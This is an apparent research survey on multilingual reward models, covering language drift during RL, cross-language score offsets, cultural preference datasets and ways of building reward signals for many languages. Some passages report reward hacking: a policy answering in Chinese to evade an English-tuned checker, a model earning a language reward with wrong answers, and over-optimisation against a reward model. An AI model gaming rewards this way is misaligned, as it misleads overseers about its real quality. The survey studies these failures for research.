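Several teams have seen policies switch languages during reward training. The case closest to a score offset between languages is in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), where a policy was trained to answer biomedical questions. Part of the reward came from a separate model that checked whether answers contradicted the evidence. All the training data were in English, but in one configuration 64.4% of the policy's answers were in Chinese. According to the paper, Chinese answers scored about as well as English ones on correctness but were less likely to be marked as contradictory, because the checker was set up for English.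 The team fixed this by instructing the policy to respond in English and retraining it.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change in a model for English and eight Indian languages. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave 8.7% of its answers in English on a test of questions about passages in Indian languages. Afterwards, it gave 91.7% in English, and its score for matching the correct answers had halved. The rewards came mostly from programs that checked mathematics, structured data and office tasks, and none of the rewards depended on the answer's language.

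The researchers then compared the model's answers to prompts it had answered in both Latin and Indian scripts. The Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average. Nearly all of this difference came from structured data and office tasks, where English names and labels may have been the correct output, and there was almost none in mathematics. The difference also fell to 0.066 when the researchers included very short answers. The result is therefore only an association between script and reward. A program that checks data formats is also very different from a model of human preferences.

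When the same team trained a policy only on data in Indian languages, with a reward for the matching script, it drifted the other way and began answering English prompts in Indian scripts. They put English prompts back into the training mixture to prevent this.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers taught a model two ways of behaving, one while reasoning in English and the other while reasoning in Chinese. They then rewarded correct answers on one of two kinds of prompt, without rewarding either language. The model shifted towards reasoning in Chinese on both kinds of prompt.

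Most other cases also involve rewards for correct answers. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), the share of a small model's responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% during training on mathematics. GRPO made mixed responses more likely because they had scored higher than the others in their groups. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on Ukrainian arithmetic problems gradually shifted towards reasoning in the main language of its pretraining.

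A reward for using the right language can prevent this. For *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral translated a tenth of its training problems into six languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This was enough to make the model follow the user's language closely. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compares training with and without a language reward. The model kept to the target language in 8.7% of cases without the reward and 99.8% with it. However, it also learned to earn the language reward with wrong answers, so the researchers added a second phase that gave this reward only when the model solved the problem.

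These cases show that a policy will change language when that earns more reward. None shows a preference-trained reward model drawing a policy towards Greek or Hindi, though the Cambridge offsets might have that effect. Most of the drift was towards English or another language with plenty of training text, probably because models solve problems more reliably in those languages. *GRPO Beyond English* cautions that the effects of such training vary so much between models and languages that a single case can mislead.

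### Is the reward model less certain?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less sure what good writing looks like in a language. They measured this uncertainty by how surprising each answer was to the base model:

total surprise = −(the sum of log P(token) over the answer's tokens)

P(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the total averaged 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew. Languages with a higher total tended to get higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 when the researchers pooled the four reward models, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for the individual models.

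But the total also depends on how many tokens an answer contains, and the same content takes more tokens in Hebrew than in English. Surprise per token was almost identical, at 34.0 and 33.5. The researchers chose the total because they argue that dividing by the number of tokens hides the extra difficulty of an unfamiliar language. If surprise per token hardly varies, though, the total mostly measures the number of tokens. Reward models might then favour Hebrew answers for the same reason they favour long English ones.

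The values per token also look too high. A model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average 11.8, so the calculation may be wrong.

Other measures avoid token probabilities. One of the reward models, URM, rates five qualities of an answer separately, and the spread of those ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average score across languages. For two prompted judges, the researchers generated five written judgements per answer and measured how much their meanings differed. The correlations were 0.68 and 0.65. This is better evidence for the uncertainty explanation. The URM result is less convincing than it looks, because the spread and the overall score come from the same five ratings and may rise together for that reason alone.

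Even if uncertainty contributes to the score differences between languages, it leaves much of them unexplained. When the researchers predicted scores from total surprise and then added the answer's language, the prediction improved significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model on harder chat, language explained a further 19% of the variation in scores.

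Uncertainty should also raise scores within a single language, so that a surprising Hindi answer scores higher than a predictable one. The results were inconsistent. In all 23 languages, URM scored more surprising answers significantly higher on safety but significantly lower on harder chat.

A simpler explanation is that reward models detect fewer flaws in languages they handle less well. A bad answer scores higher when the model fails to detect its flaws, and the Cambridge team scored only bad answers. If the models also fail to detect strengths, good answers in those languages should score lower, and scores would fall in a narrower range instead of all being higher.

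Son and colleagues found this narrower range of scores with the reading exercises in *MM-Eval*. One judge gave a good exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a bad exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic. They also tested the Skywork classifier that scored the free-speech answers, and its scores for good and bad exercises were closer together in languages with less available text.

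Earlier research had reported only that language models score answers generously. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), a language model gave most answers the top score of 2, even when native speakers disagreed or scored them lower.

### Correcting the scores for each language

If the difference were constant, developers could measure and remove it. Zhou and colleagues calculated how far each language's average score was from the overall average and subtracted that amount from every score in the language. This reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average, leaving about 12 points of an original 33. The paper also presents as a finding that the correction made every language's average score identical, but this subtraction would do that with any data.

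Some of the remaining gap may be chance, since there were only 100 answers per language in each category. Some of it reflects differences that a constant can't remove. After the correction, scores were still more spread out in English than in any other language, and about 19% of the remaining variation came from individual answers that scored unusually high or low in particular languages. Correcting each language separately also requires reliably identifying the language of a text.

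A correction based only on bad answers could widen the gap between languages for good answers. Suppose bad and good answers average 0 and 2 in English, and 0.5 and 1.5 in Hindi. Subtracting 0.5 from every Hindi score would make the bad answers equal, but good Hindi answers would then average 1, a full point below good English ones instead of half a point. Comparing overall averages would miss these differences, because with equal numbers of good and bad answers, both languages average 1. Developers would need to measure the offset at each level of quality they intend to score.

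### Whether the content is really the same

These comparisons assume that the answers are equivalent in every language. Google Translate produced the translations and humans checked them, although the Cambridge paper treats them as professional human work. *M-RewardBench* lists the lack of a comparison with human translations among its limitations. Machine translation could change an answer's quality, for example by smoothing out clumsy English or blurring the detail that made the answer harmful.

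English, the only language with original text, had the lowest average reward score. In the DIBJudge study, Zhang and colleagues found a preference for machine-translated text that was stronger where less text was available. This preference could produce both the low scores for English and the higher scores for lower-resource languages, even without a general tendency to be lenient in those languages.

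Machine translation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the exercises in *MM-Eval* were translated by people, and bad exercises still scored higher in lower-resource languages. But the bad exercises were jumbled on purpose, so their flaws differ from those of an ordinary chatbot answer. A better test would use human translations of good and bad answers, some written first in English and others in Hindi, so that the Hindi versions weren't always the translations.

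## Whether people in different language communities prefer the same answers

A reward model could give equivalent Korean and English answers identical scores and still train a policy to write Korean answers that Korean readers dislike. The risk depends on how much Korean readers' preferences differ from those of the annotators whose judgements trained the reward model.

A user with a job offer abroad, whose widowed mother wants them to stay, might ask a chatbot what to do. Readers may judge the answer on its language. A Korean answer, for example, needs natural phrasing and a suitable level of politeness. They may notice errors about local facts, such as what care the state would provide for the mother. They may have different ideas about manners, such as whether an adviser should tell the user outright to go. They may also hold different values, giving more or less weight to a child's duty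 to a parent.

Nearly everyone wants natural language and correct facts. If English-speaking annotators miss unnatural wording or a factual error in a Korean answer, they lack knowledge that Koreans have, but they want the same thing. Preferences themselves differ only on manners and values.

People are more likely to agree on a mathematical proof than on family advice, because a step in a proof either follows or doesn't, and readers who chose a flawed proof will usually accept the correction. Suppose a correct proof scores 3 points higher than a flawed one, and one community's taste in style adds 0.5 to that lead while another's subtracts 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 97% of the first community and 92% of the second prefer the correct proof. If two pieces of family advice are equally sound, the same tastes lead 62% of the first community and 38% of the second to prefer the same piece,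 so the two majorities choose different answers.

### Local knowledge

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' judgements on questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Existing datasets contained little they could use. Of 14,210 Arabic examples in Aya, a large collection of questions and answers written by people, they kept only 457 as culturally relevant. Everyday customs were especially rare, probably because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. The researchers therefore asked native speakers studying abroad to find social media posts about culture shock and write questions based on them.

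The result was 3,490 questions with about 31,700 responses, most of them from nine language models. Native speakers rated the responses from 1 to 10 for how well they matched local expectations. Guo and colleagues then trained four smaller models with DPO, using the highest-rated response to each question as the chosen answer and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. The table gives the models' average scores out of 10 on new questions, before and after training.

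| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The training sets had only 644 questions in Arabic, 757 in Japanese and 1,513 in Chinese, but Guo and colleagues report that these sets worked better than general preference datasets three to 17 times as large. They also conclude that models with more prior knowledge of a culture benefit more from this training. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama gained the most in all three languages after starting well below Gemma and Qwen.

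Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers chose CARE's questions and rated the responses, and Arab culture alone spans some twenty countries. A second group of annotators rated a sample and agreed closely with the first (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92). High agreement is easier to reach on customs, dishes and proverbs, where a native speaker can recognise a mistake, than on matters of taste. CARE is therefore good evidence that native judgements add local knowledge. It is much weaker evidence of how Chinese or Japanese users want a chatbot to speak to them, because its questions about social norms test the model's knowledge of manners, and the annotators rated cultural fit instead of choosing the answer they would most like to receive.

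*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, a reward model benchmark with a similar emphasis. It contains 8,576 tests for ten cultures, and each test has one good answer and three bad ones. Strong language models wrote the good answers using reference material about the right culture. For the bad answers, the developers gave models material about the wrong culture. The best reward model, a general Qwen3 model prompted to judge, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did better in German (83.4%) than in English (71.5%).

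Questions about values were the hardest for reward models, and results on them varied most between cultures. These questions came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics, and public opinion in each country served as the standard. A reward model can therefore lose marks for scoring an answer higher when a large minority of the country would prefer that answer.

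CARB scores predicted how useful a reward model would be in training. CARB's developers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural questions. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with under 10% for M-RewardBench. Like CARB, though, those tests largely measure cultural knowledge. The developers also found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on whether the content was right for that culture.

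### Warmth and directness

There is much less evidence about which manners people prefer. *M-RewardBench* reports a few reversed labels for refusals in Indonesian, but they are too unclear to show a cultural difference. A far larger study covers how a chatbot behaves in different languages, so its results are not evidence of what users like.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 309,815 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, on subjective tasks. The sample drew equally on three versions of Claude and the 20 languages people most often use with it. Claude labelled its answers by which of 339 values they expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then arranged the values along four axes, based on which values tended to occur together. One axis runs from warmth to rigour.

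Claude's answers differed most between languages on the axis from warmth to rigour. They leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian they leaned towards rigour, and Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the difference isn't simply due to Hindi speakers making different requests. They suggest that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker asking for feedback on the same business plan could end up with different ideas of how good it is.

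Claude may have learned to be warmer in Hindi from Hindi speakers' preferences, but there are other possible explanations. Most feedback may have come from English speakers, and training may have made Claude more rigorous in English without having the same effect in Hindi. Claude might also be imitating the Hindi text in its pretraining data. The labelling could contribute too, if Claude counts polite forms that Hindi grammar requires as a sign of warmth. Anthropic does not know which parts of the training data are responsible, or what variation users of these languages want.

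To find out what people prefer, researchers would have to show Hindi speakers and Russian speakers a warm and a rigorous assessment of the same plan and ask them to choose. Even then, people might enjoy the warm assessment but make better decisions after reading the rigorous one.

### Everyday values in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help in talking to one's mother or for a funny wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four short answers to each. One was a Llama model's ordinary answer, and the other three represented the two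 ends and the middle of a single dimension of values.

Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as autonomy, tolerance and participation. An answer counted as 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the other end. A participant's score was the average of their chosen answers.

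Participants within each country differed widely, but the five countries looked much alike. This is surprising, since Inglehart and Welzel chose these dimensions because they separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the similarity. The World Values Survey covers abortion, national pride and the importance of God, which rarely come up when people ask for travel tips or a headline.

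The evidence that the countries are similar is stronger than the evidence for how much people within them differ. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, so someone who picked at random among the three varied answers would have a one-in-four chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 and appearing to have distinct values. Some of the spread within each country must come from chance, but chance largely averages out across 3,000 people, so it can't explain why the countries' results were so close.

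The design may have hidden some differences between countries, though. A Llama model wrote all the answers in English and professional translators put them into the other languages, so Portuguese speakers, for example, saw no answers originally written by Brazilians. The team also left out a few prompts that made little sense in other countries, such as one about an American university entrance test. The survey didn't vary how polite or direct the answers were, and it included no countries in East Asia or the Arab world.

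### When all the candidate answers are alike

The same team gave the prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where their answers fell on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored in the region the models covered. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer, so we can't conclude that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. The models were from the same generation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and newer ones may behave differently.

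This uniformity limits what annotators can express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious annotator has to choose between two of them, perhaps based on length or clarity. The label then records that preference, and collecting more such labels teaches the reward model nothing about whether people prefer religious or secular replies.

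Developers normally generate candidate answers independently. On average, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and an annotator would need to read 22 or 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values the answers expressed.

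Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether the varied answers made values easier to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, they had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever answer better expressed a given value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on those choices. When the answers were generated independently, even by 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the original models only slightly more often than chance. When the training data used varied answers from a single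 model, the fine-tuned models did so in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn that judge's preferences from varied answers. It is less certain whether the method works as well for people's preferences, including ones outside these two dimensions.

The team used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and half of the annotators completed 26 or more conversations. The dataset keeps each person's choices separate, whereas HelpSteer3 filtered out pairs with strong disagreement. Researchers can therefore follow the same people across many prompts, which they need to do to distinguish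 two opposed groups from a population that is unsure.

Unlike the survey participants, these annotators were not nationally representative. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. All the annotators needed basic English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read their explanations. The team released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but warns against treating it as fully representative, because crowd-workers tend to be more educated than the public.

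### Why surveys find larger differences between countries

On more important questions, people's answers do differ between countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They trained a simple program to predict which of five countries a person came from, using only that person's answers. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

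That figure is compatible with wide disagreement inside each country. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. Guessing which of the two countries a person comes from using that answer alone would be right 60% of the time. Using answers to 40 unrelated questions that all split this way, the guess would be right about 90% of the time, even though on each question two in five people disagree with their country's majority. A country's overall pattern of answers can therefore be distinctive but still be a poor guide to what one citizen thinks about one issue.

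To make the survey usable for training, Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's views and one that doesn't. They kept only questions about what people ought to do. The first release has about 500,000 preference pairs, based on 100 people in each of 20 countries. All the text is in English, which lets researchers study differences in values separately from differences in language. But the people surveyed never saw the replies, so a language model predicted which one they would have preferred.

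The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model separately for five countries and compared each version's answers with GLOBE, a study of cultural attitudes among managers in 62 societies. The gap between the model's profile and the country's shrank by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest change, and by 27.7% for India, the largest. The five models were still much more alike than the countries are, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles.

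They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Participants picked the PLURAL-trained model's answer over the original model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. These results don't show which answer participants preferred, since an Indian who finds an answer "quintessentially Indian", as one participant put it, may not want that advice. The researchers asked about typical values because their participants, who were mostly young and male, could not represent their countries' preferences.

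For PRISM, released in 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did ask people what they preferred. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts, many on controversial subjects, and judged the answers. Only about 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English, so PRISM can show how people from different countries judge English text but not what they would want in their own languages. Agarwal and colleagues add that over 40% of the participants were in the United States or Britain. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that generating the answers independently also limited what PRISM can reveal about values.

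Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which language models favoured answers associated with Western culture. One of these, by Ryan and colleagues (2024), found that the tendency remained after preference training.

### Whether the language changes the judgement

Many annotators are bilingual. If the same person judges differently in English and in Korean, some of the apparent difference between the two language communities could come from the language of the test. Psychologists have used moral dilemmas to study whether a person's judgments change with the language.

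In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people to imagine standing on a footbridge as a runaway train approaches five people. The only way to save them is to push a heavy man off the bridge, which kills him. In the larger of two experiments, with 725 students, 18% said they would push him when they read the dilemma in their native language, and 44% when they read it in a foreign one. In a less emotional version, where pulling a switch diverts the train towards one person, 81% said they would pull it when reading in their native language, and 80% when reading in a foreign one.

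The design also tested whether the culture associated with a language explained the effect. Both groups chose to push more often in their foreign language, native English speakers in Spanish (40%, against 18% in English) and native Spanish speakers in English (47%, against 19% in Spanish). If the effect came from Spanish bringing more collective norms to mind, both groups would have chosen to push more often in Spanish. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to killing the man.

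Later research found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined studies with a total of 9,672 participants and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. The effect was larger for dilemmas like the footbridge, and there was no reliable effect for judgements of everyday moral behaviour. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, cites another meta-analysis that found only a very small effect even for footbridge-like dilemmas.

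Fluency seems to matter. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments and found the effect fairly consistently among people with intermediate skills in the foreign language, but not among highly proficient ones. Studies with plans registered in advance have given the effect less support. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reported inconsistent results from two such studies. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reported two more, which found no effect on the decisions themselves. In the first, though, people using a foreign language took longer, felt less sure and changed their minds more often.

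The effect may also occur between two local languages. In *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 103 native speakers of Chagga in Tanzania about a man who sacrifices one person to save five. Those who heard the story in Swahili, the national language, rated his morality about one point higher on a ten-point scale than those who heard it in Chagga. The sample was small, and nobody independently checked the translations, so a slight difference in wording could have contributed.

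For most chatbot answers, then, the language a fluent annotator works in probably makes little difference to which answer they prefer. It is more likely to matter when annotators with moderate English judge emotional or moral subjects in English. Their labels may also be less consistent, if Hu and colleagues' first study is a guide. Researchers who compare Koreans judging in Korean with Americans judging in English could add a third group, Koreans judging in English, to help separate the effect of the language from that of the community.

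### Whose standard a reward model should follow

Even if everyone's preferences were known, developers would still have to decide how a reward model should use them. They could apply one standard to every language, with exceptions for matters such as local law and forms of address. They could also give each community its own standard, or let each user choose. Which option gives people more of what they want depends on where their preferences differ.

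Suppose two countries have equal populations and people disagree about whether a refusal should be plain or soft. The table shows how many people would get the kind they prefer.

| Share preferring the soft refusal | One shared standard | A standard for each country | Individual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% in one country, 45% in the other | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 90% in one country, 10% in the other | 50% | 90% | 100% |

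Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that everyday requests are closer to the first row, where national standards help very little. On religion or the family, some pairs of countries may be closer to the second row. If developers create a shared standard by averaging everyone's judgements, it will mostly reflect whichever group supplied the most. But a shared standard is easier to inspect, and it treats people alike when they ask the same question in different languages.

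One objection to separate standards is that language is a poor proxy for culture. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City live in different countries, and half of the Indians in Zhang and colleagues' survey took it in English. A model can also be fluent in a language without reflecting its speakers' values. Agarwal and colleagues call regional language models "fluent but foreign" because their earlier research found that such models still reflected American values. A developer could use a person's country instead, but a model that assumes every Indian user holds the average Indian view is stereotyping. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish representing a culture from stereotyping it.

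Individual choice avoids that problem, but its perfect score in the table depends on assuming that each person's preferences are known. A new user has no history, so the developer still needs a default, which many people never change. Learning preferences from a user's conversations requires keeping personal information and could reward flattery, since a user who always prefers agreement would get more agreement.

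Under all three positions, developers will encounter some preferences they have good reason not to follow. Some people in the Integrated Values Survey said that bribery can be justified or that men should have more right to a job than women. PLURAL includes training pairs with arguments for those views because its creators chose to reproduce the survey faithfully and let others decide which values to use. The models they trained hardly moved towards the target countries' attitudes on gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change.

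One way to decide which preferences to follow is to ask who could be harmed. If Korean users like softer refusals, a developer can follow that preference without harming anyone. Advice that a daughter should give up her job because she is a woman could harm someone who may not have taken part in the conversation or the survey. The same test applies to preferences common among English-speaking annotators, which developers may overlook because they already treat them as the default. The test doesn't resolve the case of the user whose mother wants them to stay, because either choice means a loss for someone and reasonable people disagree about how much weight each person's wishes deserve. In that case, the answer can set out both considerations and include a question about what matters to the user, although how direct the question should be is again partly a matter of manners.

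## Ways to build a reward signal for many languages

A developer who wants a chatbot to answer well in twenty languages rarely has native preference data for more than a few. The simplest solution is to use an English-trained reward model directly, and this often works. Native judgements add local knowledge, as *CARE* showed with only several hundred questions per language, but someone has to collect them. Researchers have therefore tried to build reward signals from translated prompts, AI-written labels and the policy's own answers. These methods differ in cost and in whose preferences the policy learns.

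### Translated prompts and ranked answers

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) ran all three stages of RLHF separately in 26 languages, from German to Kannada. The researchers had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions, which an OpenAI model had generated from about 200 human-written examples. For each language, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 translated examples, and the model then wrote four answers to each of 42,000 further instructions. ChatGPT translated the answers into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on the remaining instructions.

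The preferences in this method come from ChatGPT, which translated the answers into English and ranked the translations. It could catch a factual mistake in a Telugu answer this way, but a fluent English translation can hide stilted Telugu.

The gains were small. With BLOOM as the base model, average accuracy on translated multiple-choice school science questions was 28.2% before training, 28.4% after fine-tuning on all 158,000 examples, and 30.0% after RLHF. In the seven low-resource languages, accuracy rose only from 25.1% to 25.6%, and guessing would give about 25%. These questions don't measure whether people would prefer the trained model's answers.

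Researchers still use the Okapi data. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a way to train a model on Okapi comparisons in several languages so that it can adapt to a new language with as few as 100 examples. The training labels are still ChatGPT's rankings from 2023, and the paper uses reward models to evaluate the results.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that multilingual models without preference training outperformed Okapi's, and they suspect that translation caused this. They still translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages, but they set up the answer pairs so that translated answers would usually rank lower. Command, a model from the company Cohere, answered each prompt in English, and a program translated the answer. Command R+, Cohere's stronger multilingual model, answered directly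 in the target language. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated answer second 91% of the time.

The researchers used this reward model to train Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, in two ways. With DPO, Aya 23 8B learned from the ranked pairs. With RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning, it generated new answers for the reward model to score. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. The table shows the share of wins and losses across all 23 languages; the rest were ties.

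| Training prompts | DPO, wins and losses | RLOO, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3%, 40.6% | 46.4%, 38.9% |
| 50,000 in five languages | 43.8%, 39.1% | 54.4%, 35.8% |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0%, 37.1% | 54.0%, 38.0% |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2%, 39.0% | 53.4%, 37.0% |

RLOO gained most from adding Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese to the English training data. The benefit extended to the 18 languages left out of that training, where the policy won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%. After English-only training, the policy won 46.3% and lost 39.3% in the 22 languages it was not trained on.

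The pairs in which translated answers lost can't explain this gain, because RLOO doesn't train on the pairs. The more likely explanation is that the reward model already scored answers well in many languages, and that the policy improved by training in several of them. The policy learned the preferences of Cohere's reward model. With 230,000 prompts, the RLOO policy got much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, since more languages and prompts give a policy more chances to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

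### Harms that only local people recognise

In those experiments, the prompts came from English. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, instead paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers marked a harm as global if people anywhere would recognise it, and as local if people would need to know a culture or its history to recognise it. In one Filipino prompt, the user asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. A foreign reader might not know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. The writers marked 49% of the Filipino prompts as local and 19% of the Arabic ones, although these shares partly reflect what each group chose to write about.

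For training, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had Command R+ write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. GPT-4 therefore decided how a model should respond to questions that native speakers had judged harmful. If Hindi speakers would rather read why a question is offensive than get a short refusal, the labels don't reflect that preference.

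Aakanksha and colleagues mixed these pairs with general ones, so that 15% of the mix concerned safety, and trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six languages. After fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO, the model gave 54.7% fewer harmful answers, and its answers to general questions beat the original's 71% of the time. GPT-4 decided which answers were harmful, and the team checked its reliability against human judgements.

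Training only on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8%, 11.6 percentage points more than training only on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, but by less. A developer who can collect only a few native prompts might therefore do best to ask for ones about local harms.

Each general pair contained a translated answer that had been preferred in an English dataset and an answer that Command R+ wrote directly. GPT-4 chose the direct answer only 56% of the time overall, so the 91% in Dang and colleagues' Cohere data probably reflects Command's weaker answers as well as the damage done by translation.

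### Scoring an answer under the English instruction

Implicit reward models depend on exact wording, which makes them risky to use for other languages. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* by changing the language of the prompt and keeping the answer unchanged.

They started from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on the English pairs in UltraFeedback. They translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the model wrote ten answers to each in the language of the prompt. To score a Spanish answer y, they paired it with the English prompt, x_en, preceded by an instruction to answer only in Spanish. If q stands for that instruction and x_en together, the score is

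score = β log(π(y|q) ÷ π_ref(y|q)) − α|y|

Here π is the DPO-trained model, π_ref is the model before DPO, |y| is the answer's length, and α sets the length penalty. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on this pair with the original Spanish prompt, and the updated model writes new answers for a second round.

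DPO on English pairs changes the model's responses to English prompts most directly, so comparing π with π_ref should be most informative when the prompt is in English. Suppose β is 0.1 and the user with the presentation writes in Spanish. With the prompt translated into English, DPO might have tripled the probability of the warm Spanish reply and halved that of the blunt one, a score difference of 0.18 before the length penalty. With the original Spanish prompt, it might have raised the two probabilities by only 20% and 10%. The difference would then be less than 0.01, and a slight change of wording could reverse it.

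Yang and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives and with a separate reward model trained on Arena votes. They measured how often each agreed with GPT-4o about which answer was better, on 100 pairs of answers per language. The table shows averages across the four languages other than English.

| Method | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 65% |
| Prompt in the answer's language, original answer | 56% |
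| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% |
| Reward model trained on Arena votes | 62% |

With 400 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about five points. Using the English prompt probably works better than using the original, but its lead over the Arena-trained reward model could be due to chance. Translating the answer was no better than guessing. An implicit reward model scores the particular words in an answer, and translation replaces them with the translator's. A judge that scores meaning, like ChatGPT in *Okapi*, should be less affected.

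The policies ranked in the same order. After one round, scoring under the original prompt improved the French answers by about four points but hardly changed the German ones, and translating the answers made the policy worse in every language except English. With the English-prompt method, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo over five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4% in two rounds. Corrected for length, it rose only from 12.3% to 18.2%, so more than half of the gain may have come from longer answers despite the penalty. In a separate experiment with lower-resource languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

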